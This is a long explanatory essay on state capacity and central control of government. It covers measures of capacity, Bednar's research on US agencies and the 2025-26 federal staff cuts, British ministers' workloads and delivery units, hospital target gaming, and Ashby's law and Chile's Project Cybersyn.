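Many researchers measure state capacity by tax revenue as a share of national income. To collect taxes, a state has to find people, keep records on them, rely on its collectors and punish those who do not pay, so the share reflects several abilities. But a capable government may choose to tax lightly. The share also does not show where the money comes from. If two countries each collect 15 per cent of national income, one from customs duties at a single port and the other from the incomes of millions of workers, they get the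 same score, even though the second needs far better records. Some scholars, including Rogers and Weller (2013) in *Income taxation and the validity of state capacity indicators*, prefer to look at taxes that are hard to administer.

Another measure is how often a country holds a census, since census takers have to reach every district. But frequency does not show whether the count was accurate. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang test accuracy using the ages people report. Where the state gives people little reason to know their exact age, many choose one ending in 0 or 5. A census with far too many 40-year-olds and too few 41-year-olds therefore suggests a society that is not very legible to the state. However, better schooling might make reported ages more accurate even if officials kept no better records.

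Scholars also often infer capacity from results such as vaccination or crime rates, as *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor and colleagues 2020) points out. Poor results may mean that a government could not do better, or that it did not try.

Composite indices combine many indicators in the hope that their errors will partly cancel out. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) uses 21 indicators of three abilities, which are raising revenue, keeping order and administering policy. It covers up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. Its statistical model treats capacity as an unobserved trait that affects all the indicators, and estimates the level that best accounts for them. Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate the three abilities separately, but only a model with a single dimension worked consistently. They conclude that the three are closely connected in practice.

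The index correlates at 0.83 with the World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system, at 0.66 with the tax share and at 0.59 with census frequency. Its correlation with police officers per head is only 0.03, perhaps because weak governments hire more police in response to disorder.

Hanson and Sigman checked their state capacity index against an experiment by other researchers, who posted ten letters to non-existent addresses in each of 159 countries. The postal services returned about 60 per cent of them. Among countries of similar wealth, one extra point on the index, which runs from about −2.3 to 3, went with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and returns about 69 days faster.

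Several of the index's indicators are experts' ratings, which may partly reflect a country's reputation. The index also gives one number for a whole country, so it cannot show that a government has an excellent central bank but a very poor immigration service. It is also out of date. The copy that the University of Gothenburg's data service downloaded in November 2025, listed as QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, still ended in 2015.

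### Bednar's study of control and capacity

Differences in capacity between agencies matter more to a president than the national average, because each order goes to particular agencies. The law professor Nicholas Bednar measured these differences in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (2025). He defines capacity for policymaking as the expertise, experience and teamwork that enable an agency to choose between options and complete the legal procedures. Control is the ability to direct that capacity towards the policies one prefers. Capacity does not depend on willingness, so an agency that could write a rule but refuses still has capacity, though the president lacks control over it.

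Writing a rule can take a great deal of capacity. The Food and Drug Administration received more than 710,000 public comments on its 1996 tobacco rules, and needed a separate warehouse and dozens of temporary workers working in two shifts to review them. Mistakes are also easy to make, and the Environmental Protection Agency once had to amend a rule on kilns because a faulty formula implied that a person could safely eat 4.4 pounds of hazardous residue a day.

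Bednar used a survey of federal executives from the second half of 2020 to find out who controls agencies' plans. The survey went to 16,232 people, and about 9 per cent completed it. The 492 respondents who worked on rules rated how much nine groups influenced which rules their agency planned to write. Those in ordinary executive agencies gave the highest ratings to political appointees, the White House and the president's budget office. Those in independent commissions also rated appointees highest, but rated the White House below career staff, Congress and the regulated industries. In executive agencies, 77 per cent of respondents said policy had changed moderately or significantly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, compared with 60 per cent in commissions.

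Bednar concludes that presidents largely succeed in setting agencies' agendas, while officials told Bernstein and Rodríguez that they rarely knew of a presidential preference on a specific question. Both can be true because Bednar counts appointees as the president's proxies, and an appointee can steer an agency in the president's general direction without the president knowing about any particular rule. The questions about rulemaking also covered only one administration, though a broader question about policy influence produced similar answers in 2014.

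For capacity, he used more than 115 million personnel records of white-collar employees from 1998 to 2021. Most people appear many times, because the government takes a new snapshot every quarter. He picked out occupations that involve making policy, such as lawyers, budget analysts and scientists, and calculated five figures for each agency:

- the number of these employees
- the proportion of them with a college degree
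- their average length of service
- their average salary
- their share of the agency's white-collar workforce

A statistical model combined the five into yearly scores for 261 agencies, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.68. Independent commissions averaged 0.41 and executive agencies −0.07. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission scored high. Department of Homeland Security bureaus scored among the lowest, although Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden all relied on the department to change immigration policy.

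### The effect of capacity on finishing rules

Bednar then followed 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. He left out routine rules and any that a previous president had begun. The agencies finished 64 per cent of them before the term ended. An unfinished rule is of little use to a president who loses the next election, because the successor can withdraw it.

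He used a Cox model, which medical researchers apply to patient survival times, to estimate how different factors change the rate at which agencies finish pending rules. Besides capacity, he included the agency's legal independence, its ideological distance from the president, its workload, its use of contractors and which president was in office.

Bednar reports that, at any given moment, an agency one standard deviation above average in capacity was 57 per cent more likely to finish a pending rule, and an agency one standard deviation below was about 26 per cent less likely. These figures compare how quickly agencies finish rules, so the difference in the number finished by a given date is smaller. If a typical agency would finish 64 out of 100 rules by that date, the higher-capacity agency would finish about 80 and the lower-capacity one about 53.

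Even that probably overstates the difference for most agencies. The percentages appear to describe agencies with no legal independence and no ideological distance from the president. In the model, capacity has less effect as either increases. When both are at their average values, the published coefficients imply that the strong agency works only about 20 per cent faster than a typical one and would finish about 71 rules out of 100.

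### Why control and capacity are complements

Bednar argues that presidential control and agency capacity are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. An agency that the president does not control may refuse to do what he wants, and an agency without capacity cannot do it even if it is willing. If so, a president cannot make up for a weak agency by supervising it more closely.

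Bednar's model of all the rules supports this. Among strong agencies, one extra point on a scale of legal independence from 0 to about 3 goes with a completion rate about a quarter lower, while among weak agencies it makes a difference of only about 4 per cent. A president therefore gains a lot from closer control of a strong agency but almost nothing from closer control of a weak one. However, this pattern was less clear when Bednar looked only at agencies the president had publicly made a priority, and it disappeared when he left out the independent commissions. The evidence that capacity matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that it determines how much a president gains from control.

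Factors other than capacity could also explain the differences in speed. Agencies' capacity scores hardly changed over the period, so Bednar had to compare different agencies rather than the same agency before and after a change in capacity. Homeland Security may finish rules slowly because immigration rules are more controversial than financial ones, or because its statutes are harder to apply. Commissions may be faster because they did not have to send their rules to the White House for review. However, Bednar accounts for agency independence and still finds an effect of capacity when he looks only at executive agencies.

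He also measured capacity before each president took office, so the new president's rules cannot have caused it. But earlier presidents and Congresses may have built up the agencies that already found rules easy to write. The share of rules that agencies finish also doesn't show whether the rules are good. Trump's agencies finished 68 per cent of theirs, the highest share under the three presidents, but had the poor record in court that Nou describes.

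### Obedience without capacity

Suppose a president's orders reach every official intact and nobody refuses to carry them out. If he orders ten new rules and the agency has only enough lawyers and economists to write three, the other seven will still have to wait. He can decide which three come first, but dismissing the agency's head will not produce the rest.

Weak agencies can also use up their superiors' time. Until 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had no central policy office. As Bednar recounts, it sent decisions to the White House instead, including the choice of uniforms for border guards. Presidential aides had close control over the department, but these decisions took some of their limited time.

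Bednar's results suggest that *Trump v. Slaughter* could help presidents a great deal, because the ruling extended their control to independent commissions, which have some of the most capable staff in government. But Bednar suspects that the commissions attracted such staff partly because the law protected them from political pressure. He cites research in which employees who saw their agency as highly politicised were a third more likely to say they intended to leave. If staff do leave, the commissions that the president now controls will become less capable.

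### The staff cuts since 2025

Bednar finished his article as Trump's second administration began cutting the federal workforce. He predicted that lack of capacity would hinder the president more than lack of control. He expected this to be true even of deregulation, because repealing a rule takes the same legal steps as making one.

An early case supported him. In the first weeks of the term, opponents filed about 80 lawsuits that the Justice Department's branch for defending federal policies had to handle. The branch had lost half its staff. When a judge asked one of its lawyers why the government had not produced documents in a case about the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency, he replied that he had not had a day off since the inauguration. The cuts were therefore making it harder for the president to defend his own policies.

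The administration also dismissed nuclear safety workers at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and then had trouble reaching them to offer their jobs back. By October 2026 the agency had lost more workers than it had gained through recent hiring. GAO auditors found that the government had cut back oversight of nuclear material security because of staff reductions (Newhouse 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). This is the clearest example of agencies cutting back work because they had too few people.

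Other losses affect what the government can know. The cuts hit the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau hard, and experts told Heckman that replacing the lost expertise would take time (*Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records that Bednar used, shrank by a third (Heckman, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*, 2026).

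Agencies have replaced some of the employees who took deferred resignation, an offer of several months' pay in return for leaving. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse 2026) describes an analysis of these replacements. The personnel office disputed the findings and said the same analysis showed that about 85 per cent of the departures had gone unfilled. The two figures imply roughly 137,000 departures. The replacements suggest that agencies could not do without some of those posts. The administration sent layoff notices to thousands of employees during the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, but later dropped that policy in a settlement with unions, according to *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions* (Heckman 2026).

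These reports do not show how much the cuts have reduced capacity overall. Bednar's scores end in 2021, and his comparison of agencies cannot predict what happens when one agency suddenly loses much of its staff. Some work may also have stopped because the administration did not want it done, which would be a sign of control.

The total number of departures matters less than who left. The commentary *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* (Akram 2026) argues that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size. In a smaller example from Trump's first term, the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, lost 34 per cent of its employees with at least 25 years' experience, and staff blamed the loss for delays in issuing policy and guidance. Across the government, the average policymaking employee in Bednar's data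 had served for 15.6 years, which someone who joined the civil service in 2026 would reach in about 2042.

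## Ministers' workloads and prime ministers' delivery units

British ministers have far less time than career officials to learn their jobs. Cabinet ministers served an average of 2.1 years between 1974 and 2023. Of the 17 countries compared in The Guardian's *UK cabinet ministers serve an average of 2.1 years in office* (2024), only Australia, France and Italy had shorter averages. Junior ministers, who run parts of a department under its secretary of state, served 21 months on average, according to Johnstone's *Decide how to run your private office* (2019).

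Some posts change hands even faster. *Government reshuffles*, a 2020 report from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 18 housing ministers since 1997. According to the institute, half of all ministers were in new jobs after the September 2025 reshuffle. A new prime minister took office ten months later. If a cabinet minister needs six months to learn a subject, that takes up about a quarter of the average term. Ken Clarke, a former chancellor, said that ministers feel in control after about two years, and then the prime minister rings to move them to another department (The Irish Times' *Ministers reveal the mysteries of the cabinet merry-go-round*).

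### The private office and the red box

Every minister has a private office, a small team of civil servants who keep the minister's diary, sort papers and pass decisions back to the department. A secretary of state typically has five to 18 such staff, according to the Institute for Government's *Ministers' private offices*, which takes that range from a 2010 news report. The staff normally stay when the minister leaves.

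Officials who need a decision from a minister write a submission, a paper that explains the issue and recommends what to do. The minister's private office checks it, often summarises it, and decides how soon the minister should see it. The submission then goes into the red box with draft letters, speaking notes and briefings. Many ministers take the box home and work through it in the evenings and at weekends, as the Institute for Government's *Managing your diary as a minister* describes.

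A decision can be slow because officials delay the submission, rather than because the minister is short of time. In Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority*, an official described seeing submissions circulate for months while colleagues argued over the wording, without the minister knowing they existed. In November 2026 the Institute for Government's *How to improve the ministerial submissions system* called the system "outdated and dysfunctional".

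Ministers also have work outside their departments, because most of them, unlike American cabinet secretaries, sit in the legislature and represent a constituency. *Ministers reflect on the civil service* (McAlary and Bryer, 2026) quotes 50 former ministers from the institute's archive of interviews. Sajid Javid, another former chancellor, recalled back-to-back meetings with no time allowed for getting to Parliament or going to the toilet. David Hanson, a minister in Northern Ireland when London governed it directly, had six departments and a private secretary for each (Institute for Government, *Ministers reflect*, 2022). *A 3am A&E trip and 'Yes, Minister' moments* (Owen, 2023) reports that Chloe Smith ended up in hospital after working too hard.

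These are recollections, so they are weaker evidence about working hours than American presidents' diaries. They are more useful for showing what happens to matters a minister is not watching. Francis Maude, the minister responsible for government efficiency, once complained publicly about wasteful procurement. When a retired department head replied that officials had known about it for ages, Maude wanted to know why none of them had done anything.

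Baroness Warsi, a Foreign Office minister, found that when she told officials her priorities, they agreed politely but often carried on as before. It is unclear from her account whether they were refusing or had too much other work. In another post she chose people for her private office and made each responsible for pushing particular matters while she was away. Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, had the opposite problem, in that a minister's casual remark could lead officials to produce a paper about it four weeks later.

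Experienced ministers ration their attention. Philip Hammond, chancellor from 2016 to 2019, advised others to take control of their diaries at once, before civil servants filled them "with rubbish". He also had Treasury officials send him minor news twice a day in single paragraphs, and the practice became routine.

Ministers have few political staff to help them. A cabinet minister usually has two or three special advisers, the British equivalent of political appointees. The whole government has had little more than a hundred in recent years, a small fraction of the number an American president appoints. Civil servants may not write party-political material, so Javid's officials left gaps in his speeches for his special advisers to fill.

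A minister depends on career officials to check on other career officials. Clarke thought a good private secretary told him what the department was really doing, and he had no doubt that the secretary also told the department what Clarke was doing. From 2013 the government let senior ministers choose a larger personal staff of civil servants, special advisers and outside appointees. Few departments took up the offer, and the Cabinet Office ended the scheme in 2017.

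### Why the prime minister has a small office

A prime minister chairs the cabinet and usually leads the largest party in Parliament, but the departments have the lawyers, economists and budgets, and most of the legal powers. A prime minister unhappy with hospital waiting times can replace the health secretary in an afternoon, but has no staff who run hospitals.

The prime minister's own office, known as No.10 after its Downing Street address, contains a private office, a policy unit, special advisers and the people who organise the prime minister's day. It has a few hundred staff, in a civil service of more than half a million. No.10 is formally part of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others, and units for strategy or delivery have moved back and forth between the two, as the Institute for Government explains.

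Urgent business takes up much of this small staff's time. The Future Governance Forum's *Andy Burnham needs to make Downing Street work for him* found that events drew in everyone in the building and crowded out long-term thinking. A prime minister who wants steady progress on hospitals or schools needs some staff who will keep working on them during a crisis.

### How the Delivery Unit worked

Tony Blair created the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit after winning a second term in June 2001. Progress in education had impressed his advisers, as had Michael Barber, who had led much of the work there, according to the History of Government blog's *The art of delivery* (2022). Barber and Jeremy Heywood, Blair's principal private secretary, planned to apply the same methods to other public services (Centre for Public Impact's *The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit (PMDU) in the UK*). The unit had about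 40 staff under Barber and lasted until 2010.

Barber began by limiting the number of priorities. Since 1998 departments had signed public service agreements, which promised results in return for their budgets. These agreements contained about 160 targets across government. According to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*, the unit followed 17 agreements in four departments, covering health, education, crime and transport.

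Each priority needed a target with a number and a date. Officials then drew a trajectory, a forecast of where the figure should be at each point on the way. The simplest trajectory is a straight line. If the figure starts at *p*₀ and must reach a goal *g* after *T* periods, its value after *t* periods should be

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ + (*g* − *p*₀) × *t*/*T*.

In 2002, for example, about 77 per cent of patients in English emergency departments left within four hours, and the government eventually set a target of 98 per cent. A straight-line trajectory to that target over eight quarters would rise by 2.6 points a quarter and reach 87.5 per cent after one year. If the actual figure was then 82 per cent, the prime minister would know that the plan was 5.5 points behind, with a year left to correct it. Real trajectories often bent, because new clinics and contracts improve performance only once they start.

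The unit collected the data regularly and compared them with the trajectories. Barber sent Blair short notes on progress, and every two or three months Blair held a "stocktake" with the ministers and senior officials from each department. Everyone saw the same charts. Departments remained responsible for results, but they knew when the prime minister would next ask about them.

If progress stalled, staff from the unit and the department visited hospitals, schools or police forces to find out why, and agreed on a remedy. The visits let them bypass several layers of summaries. Barber's list of the model's features, reported by the Institute for Government, ends with persistence, which meant keeping the same priorities when the government was tempted to change them in response to events.

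### What the prime minister's time bought

If each of the four departments had a one-hour stocktake every two months, Blair would have spent 24 hours a year in these meetings, or about 85 minutes on each of the 17 agreements. The same 24 hours spread over 160 targets would have allowed nine minutes for each target.

The unit thus made better use of Blair's attention but did not increase it. Its staff could follow more figures than he could, so he did not have to find out for himself which ones were off track. But departments cooperated largely because Blair cared about the results, and his interest could not extend to every programme. If the unit had followed all 160 targets, departments would have taken its requests much less seriously. Stocktakes also took time he could have spent on other work.

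### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

Most of the best evidence on this style of government concerns hospitals. Under a policy critics called "targets and terror", England lowered the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment in steps, from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, and from 2001 published star ratings for hospitals, based largely on waiting targets. Managers of hospitals with no stars risked losing their jobs, and six of the chief executives of the first twelve such hospitals did.

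Waiting times might have fallen anyway, because the government was also spending much more on health. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar tax-funded health service but whose devolved government did not adopt the English regime.

Their method, called difference in differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England. In an invented example, if the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 15 percentage points in England and by 3 in Scotland, the estimated effect would be 12 percentage points. The method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

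Propper and colleagues looked at the shares of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months. England improved relative to Scotland in both the published and unpublished data, although the size of the difference depended on which data they used. In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they also compared hospitals within England. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work, or that patients were less healthy when they left.

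This is good evidence that the English regime reduced long waits. It is weaker evidence for the Delivery Unit itself, because Scotland lacked the star ratings and the dismissals as well as a prime minister's stocktakes. The health department could have imposed the ratings and dismissals without a unit in Downing Street.

### Gaming the targets

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) examined how hospitals and ambulance services responded to the same regime, using three ideas from studies of Soviet planning. Managers may hold back this year so that next year's target is lower (the ratchet effect). Managers already above a target may let their performance slip towards it, because exceeding it brings no reward. Any manager may also improve the measured figure at the expense of something unmeasured.

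| Target | Reported result | How some organisations met it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leave within four hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Brought in extra staff for the week of measurement; kept patients in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | Weakest services rose from about 40% to nearly 70% | About a third of services altered recorded times |
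| Shorter waits for planned treatment | Very long waits almost disappeared | Nine hospital trusts improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records |

The ambulance figures are the least trustworthy. Response times should be spread fairly smoothly around eight minutes, but some services reported many arrivals just inside that limit and very few just after it. Each service also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls classified that way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. A service could therefore change its score by reclassifying calls, without any ambulance arriving sooner.

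Some of the harm fell on patients whom no target covered. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for first appointments partly by cancelling or delaying follow-up visits, and a senior doctor there estimated that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood argued that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government had not audited the figures systematically. The comparison with Scotland makes it likely that much of the fall in surgical waits was genuine, but Propper's average results are compatible with serious harm at particular hospitals. The Bristol case would not have appeared as a problem on a chart of first appointments, so Blair could see such cases only if someone looked at more than the target.

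They suggested less predictable measurement and more inspection in person. Both would make gaming harder, but they would also take staff time, which the charts were meant to save.

### Copies and closures

Other governments copied the unit. Malaysia set up its Performance Management and Delivery Unit, known as Pemandu, in 2009 under Prime Minister Najib Razak. It began with six national priorities, including crime, corruption and urban transport, and brought officials and outsiders together in "labs" for several weeks to write detailed plans. Tanzania borrowed the Malaysian version for its Big Results Now programme, launched in 2013.

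An Institute for Government study, described by Dunton (2017) in *New research*, found that delivery units had become a "multi-million pound industry" by 2017, but that governments were closing them almost as fast as they opened them. It listed eight recent closures outside Whitehall, with examples in Australia, Chile, Tanzania and Wales. Malaysia began moving the work of its delivery unit, Pemandu, into the ordinary civil service the same year.

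Many of these units probably closed because they depended on one leader. A department has statutes, a budget and a minister to defend it, whereas a delivery unit matters mainly because the leader attends its meetings. A successor may see the unit as a predecessor's project, as new presidents did in Chile and Tanzania. Leaders can also lose interest, or add priorities until the unit is following too many to press hard on any.

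David Cameron abolished the British unit in 2010, after his party campaigned against centrally set targets. Two years later his government created another team to track progress on its priorities. Closing a unit therefore does not show that its method failed, and a government may soon need one again.

### The centre of British government in late 2026

Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in 2024, began with five "missions" and a Mission Delivery Unit in the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *From missions to milestones* recounts how the missions gave way to six milestones and then to three priorities: living standards, the health service, and secure borders and communities. In September 2025 Starmer moved the work into No.10 under a senior minister, Darren Jones. In *How Keir Starmer's government can be built for delivery*, Conway and Howes advised Jones to learn from Barber's unit,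 which many still regard as the "gold standard". Starmer had changed his set of priorities twice in little more than a year, which was far from Barber's idea of persistence.

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and immediately reorganised the centre. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes four main parts:

- The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet contains No.10 and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet directly.
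- No.10 North, within that office, takes over local growth and devolution policy from the Treasury and the housing department.
- The OneGov Delivery Agency runs shared services such as recruitment, pensions and official cars. Despite its name, it is not a delivery unit in Barber's sense.
- A smaller Cabinet Office survives and leads on the civil service's use of AI.

Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, leads the new office. Markson noted in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026) that an Institute for Government commission had recommended something similar in 2024. The commission's report, *Power with purpose* (2024), also recommended that the government agree its priorities at the start of a parliament and that a small committee of senior ministers help run the government.

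The Institute for Government objected that Burnham had kept the old Cabinet Office open. Abolishing it would have forced him and Romeo to decide which functions needed to be near the prime minister. The criticism is reasonable because every extra function at the centre can produce questions that only the prime minister can settle. However, Burnham did move several functions out, including equality policy and the public sector fraud team.

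Another 2026 reform gives each department its own delivery unit, according to Global Government Forum's *Each UK government department gets dedicated delivery unit*. This could help secretaries of state, who have had few staff of their own to follow up decisions. It also extends the method to many more subjects than Barber's unit covered. The prime minister can review only a few of them in person, so the rest will depend on how much time secretaries of state give them.

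In December 2026 the Institute for Government's *Andy Burnham's 10-year plan* argued that Burnham's long-term programme still needed "delivery architecture". Cabinet ministers stay in post for an average of 2.1 years, so nearly five in succession would have to carry out any part of a ten-year plan.

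## Computer systems for control from the centre

Tony Blair's Delivery Unit needed about 40 people to follow 17 agreements closely. Some scientists and engineers hoped computers would let a government follow far more. Many of them worked in cybernetics, a field that compared control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. One of its best-known results is a theorem about how much any controller can control.

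### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained the theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a game for two players. The first player, who represents disturbances, picks a row of the table below. The second, who represents a regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the second player wants it to be *a* every time.

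| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without response γ, it would lose whenever the other player picked row 3. No letter appears twice in any column, so the same response to two disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

Ashby proved that in any table with this property, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Nine disturbances and three responses, for example, leave at least three. He called the number of distinct possibilities "variety". If variety is measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

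*V*ₒ ≥ *V*ᴅ − *V*ʀ,

where the three terms are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. Eight disturbances amount to 3 bits, because 2³ is 8, and two responses amount to 1 bit. The outcomes must then have at least 2 bits of variety, which means four different results.

Some disturbances do no harm even if nobody responds. A factory with a month's coal in its yard can keep running when a coal train is a week late. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts a further term for such buffering. It also rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. For example, a bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison.

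One of Ashby's exercises describes a general whose position resembles a president's. The general faces ten enemy divisions, and each can vary its movements by a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of that total. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits, less than 4 per cent of the total. More signallers would tell him more about the enemy but would not increase the number of orders he can give.

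Ashby also applied the law to dictators, writing that Hitler's supposedly total control of Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more" by this measure. He admitted that this claim would have to be tested in the future. It is hard to see how anyone could do so, because nobody can list all the disturbances a government faces, and their number depends on how finely one sorts them. The law is more useful as a reason to doubt that one person can respond separately to everything in a country.

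### Beer and management by exception

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, made Ashby's law a foundation of his work. He reasoned that if the centre can never have enough responses of its own, most of the responding has to happen lower down. Managers could treat each factory as a "black box", watching its inputs and outputs without studying everything inside. Factories should also have direct links with one another, so that one could adjust to another's problem without an order from above.

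Beer's Viable System Model, which he based on the human nervous system, had five levels. The lower three ran daily operations and passed only the most important information upwards, which left the upper two free to plan. If 100 factories each report ten figures a day, a filter that passes on only the most unusual 1 per cent reduces 1,000 figures to ten. A minister can read ten figures, but depends on whoever set the filter to decide which ones matter.

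Beer wanted officials to act as soon as they had good information, without waiting for bureaucratic procedures. The historian Eden Medina objects in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that Beer did not explain how to tell bureaucracy from checks and balances, which may also slow action but prevent abuse.

### The parts of Project Cybersyn

Beer got the chance to try his ideas on Chile's whole economy. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other important industrial enterprises. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, helped lead this work at the State Development Corporation and needed a way to manage the new public sector. He wrote to Beer in July 1971, and Beer arrived that November.

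Beer explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and quickly saw the biological parallel. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the model's top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." The story comes mainly from Beer, although his interpreter confirmed it to Medina (2012, an excerpt from *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

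Project Cybersyn had four parts, the first of which was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over communication lines. The national computer centre could spare only one of its four mainframes, so the factories had to share it. The state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage, which let the team start without imports, according to Medina's account, *Project Cybersyn*. Team members sometimes offered managers a free telex to win their support. Beer described the system as real-time control, but each firm could send data only once a day, according to a passage quoted by the P2P Foundation.

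The second part, Cyberstride, was the filtering software. Engineers visited each enterprise, chose the figures to track and set an acceptable range for each. The program then used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new data arrive. If a mill that normally produced 100 tonnes a day reported 80, the cause might be a single bad day, a permanent drop or the start of a decline. The next few reports would make one explanation more likely. If the figures suggested a lasting problem, the program would issue a warning. The factory was supposed to receive the warning first and have time to fix the problem before anyone told the levels above.

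CHECO, an economic simulator, was meant to let officials try out long-term policies before adopting them. The fourth part was a hexagonal operations room with fiberglass chairs and screens on the walls. Buttons in the armrests let users choose which charts to see.

By January 1973 the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator, but these were not necessarily useful. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a critical reading of Medina's book, concludes that Cyberstride returned results too slowly to give early warning of problems. He also finds no sign that any decision-maker consulted the simulator's models. The screens in the operations room showed slides, with no connection to a computer, and graphic designers had to draw every chart by hand. Allende visited the room in December 1972 but never formally opened it.

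The team also had little power over the factories. It could install a telex machine but could not make managers send figures or act on the warnings, and many managers were not convinced the system was worth their time. Better software could have shortened the delays but would not have given the team authority over the managers.

### The October strike

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest against the government, and some blocked roads. Business associations supported them, and the United States gave the strikers substantial funds. Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade union representatives. Telex machines linked it to other centres for industry, energy, transport, food supplies and other fields.

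Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike. A factory manager who was running out of fuel could report it to the committee for that industry, which then looked for another enterprise with fuel to spare. Officials also used the network to find available trucks and open roads. They sent orders back over the same network, bypassing the usual bureaucracy, and the typed messages gave them a record they could check for mistakes.

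According to Medina, the network helped the government survive the strike, and both Cybersyn team members and outsiders who used it agreed. Shalizi accepts that it gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but points out that this use did not depend on Cyberstride or the operations room. He thinks telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended on 2 November with a political compromise, in which Allende brought senior generals into the cabinet.

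Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the benefit. He used monthly data for twenty industrial sectors and an economic model to predict how much output each would lose without trucks. The strike cut total industrial output by about 9 per cent. The four sectors the government had given priority exceeded the model's predictions by an average of 17 index points.

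This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. If the priority label had been assigned to sectors at random, a gap as large as the real one would have appeared about one time in ten. The sectors that did well also tended to have state-owned enterprises, simple supply chains and help from the military with distribution, so the network may not fully explain their success. Food and beverages, which needed the most coordination, gained no measurable protection from being a priority.

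The command centre also used a great deal of the leadership's attention. For about four weeks, the most senior people in the government concentrated on keeping goods moving. No government can gather its cabinet in one place for every problem, so the strike is weak evidence of how well the network would have helped with ordinary business.

A second truck strike began in August 1973. The network again helped locate trucks and supplies, but it could not protect them from physical attack, and 20 people had died by mid-August. Flores already doubted that the system could do much about Chile's larger problems, such as inflation, lack of foreign credit and the danger of a coup. The coup came on 11 September. The military stopped the project, and one soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife.

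### Whether Cybersyn protected the factories' autonomy

Critics at the time saw Cybersyn as a tool for central control. In January 1973 the British newspaper The Observer ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and claimed that the system had secretly begun to control the whole economy. Medina rejects this description. The single mainframe could not run an economy, and people still had to solve any problem the program reported.

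Medina takes more seriously the fear of what the system could become. In practice, when Cyberstride found an abnormal figure, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director all at once, so the factory lost the private time to respond that was supposed to protect its independence. She judges that such safeguards "were not very strong", because they depended on office routines that anyone in charge could change. The military government of Brazil and the apartheid government of South Africa both invited Beer to build similar systems, which dismayed him.

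The claim that workers would take part was also weak. Beer wanted them to model their own factories, but engineers did most of the modelling. Some of the engineers' methods resembled Taylorism, in which managers time each task and gain more control over how people work. Like the land registers that Scott described, the models included only what their makers had chosen to measure.

Raúl Espejo, the project's director, had seen part of the danger and warned Beer that a science that considered control but ignored power "might be used for social repression". Beer replied that he could not write his next book in one lecture. *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, goes further than Medina and calls the project a "masterful branding effort". That seems a fair description of the operations room but too harsh on the telex network, which was useful.

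Shalizi compares Cybersyn's finished design to a modern dashboard, a screen that tracks performance figures and flags unusual ones. Its political effect would have depended on who could see the figures, who could act on them, and whether they were reported honestly. Cybersyn never became important enough to give managers much reason to falsify their figures, as some English ambulance services later did to meet targets.

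### Why the Soviet Union did not build OGAS

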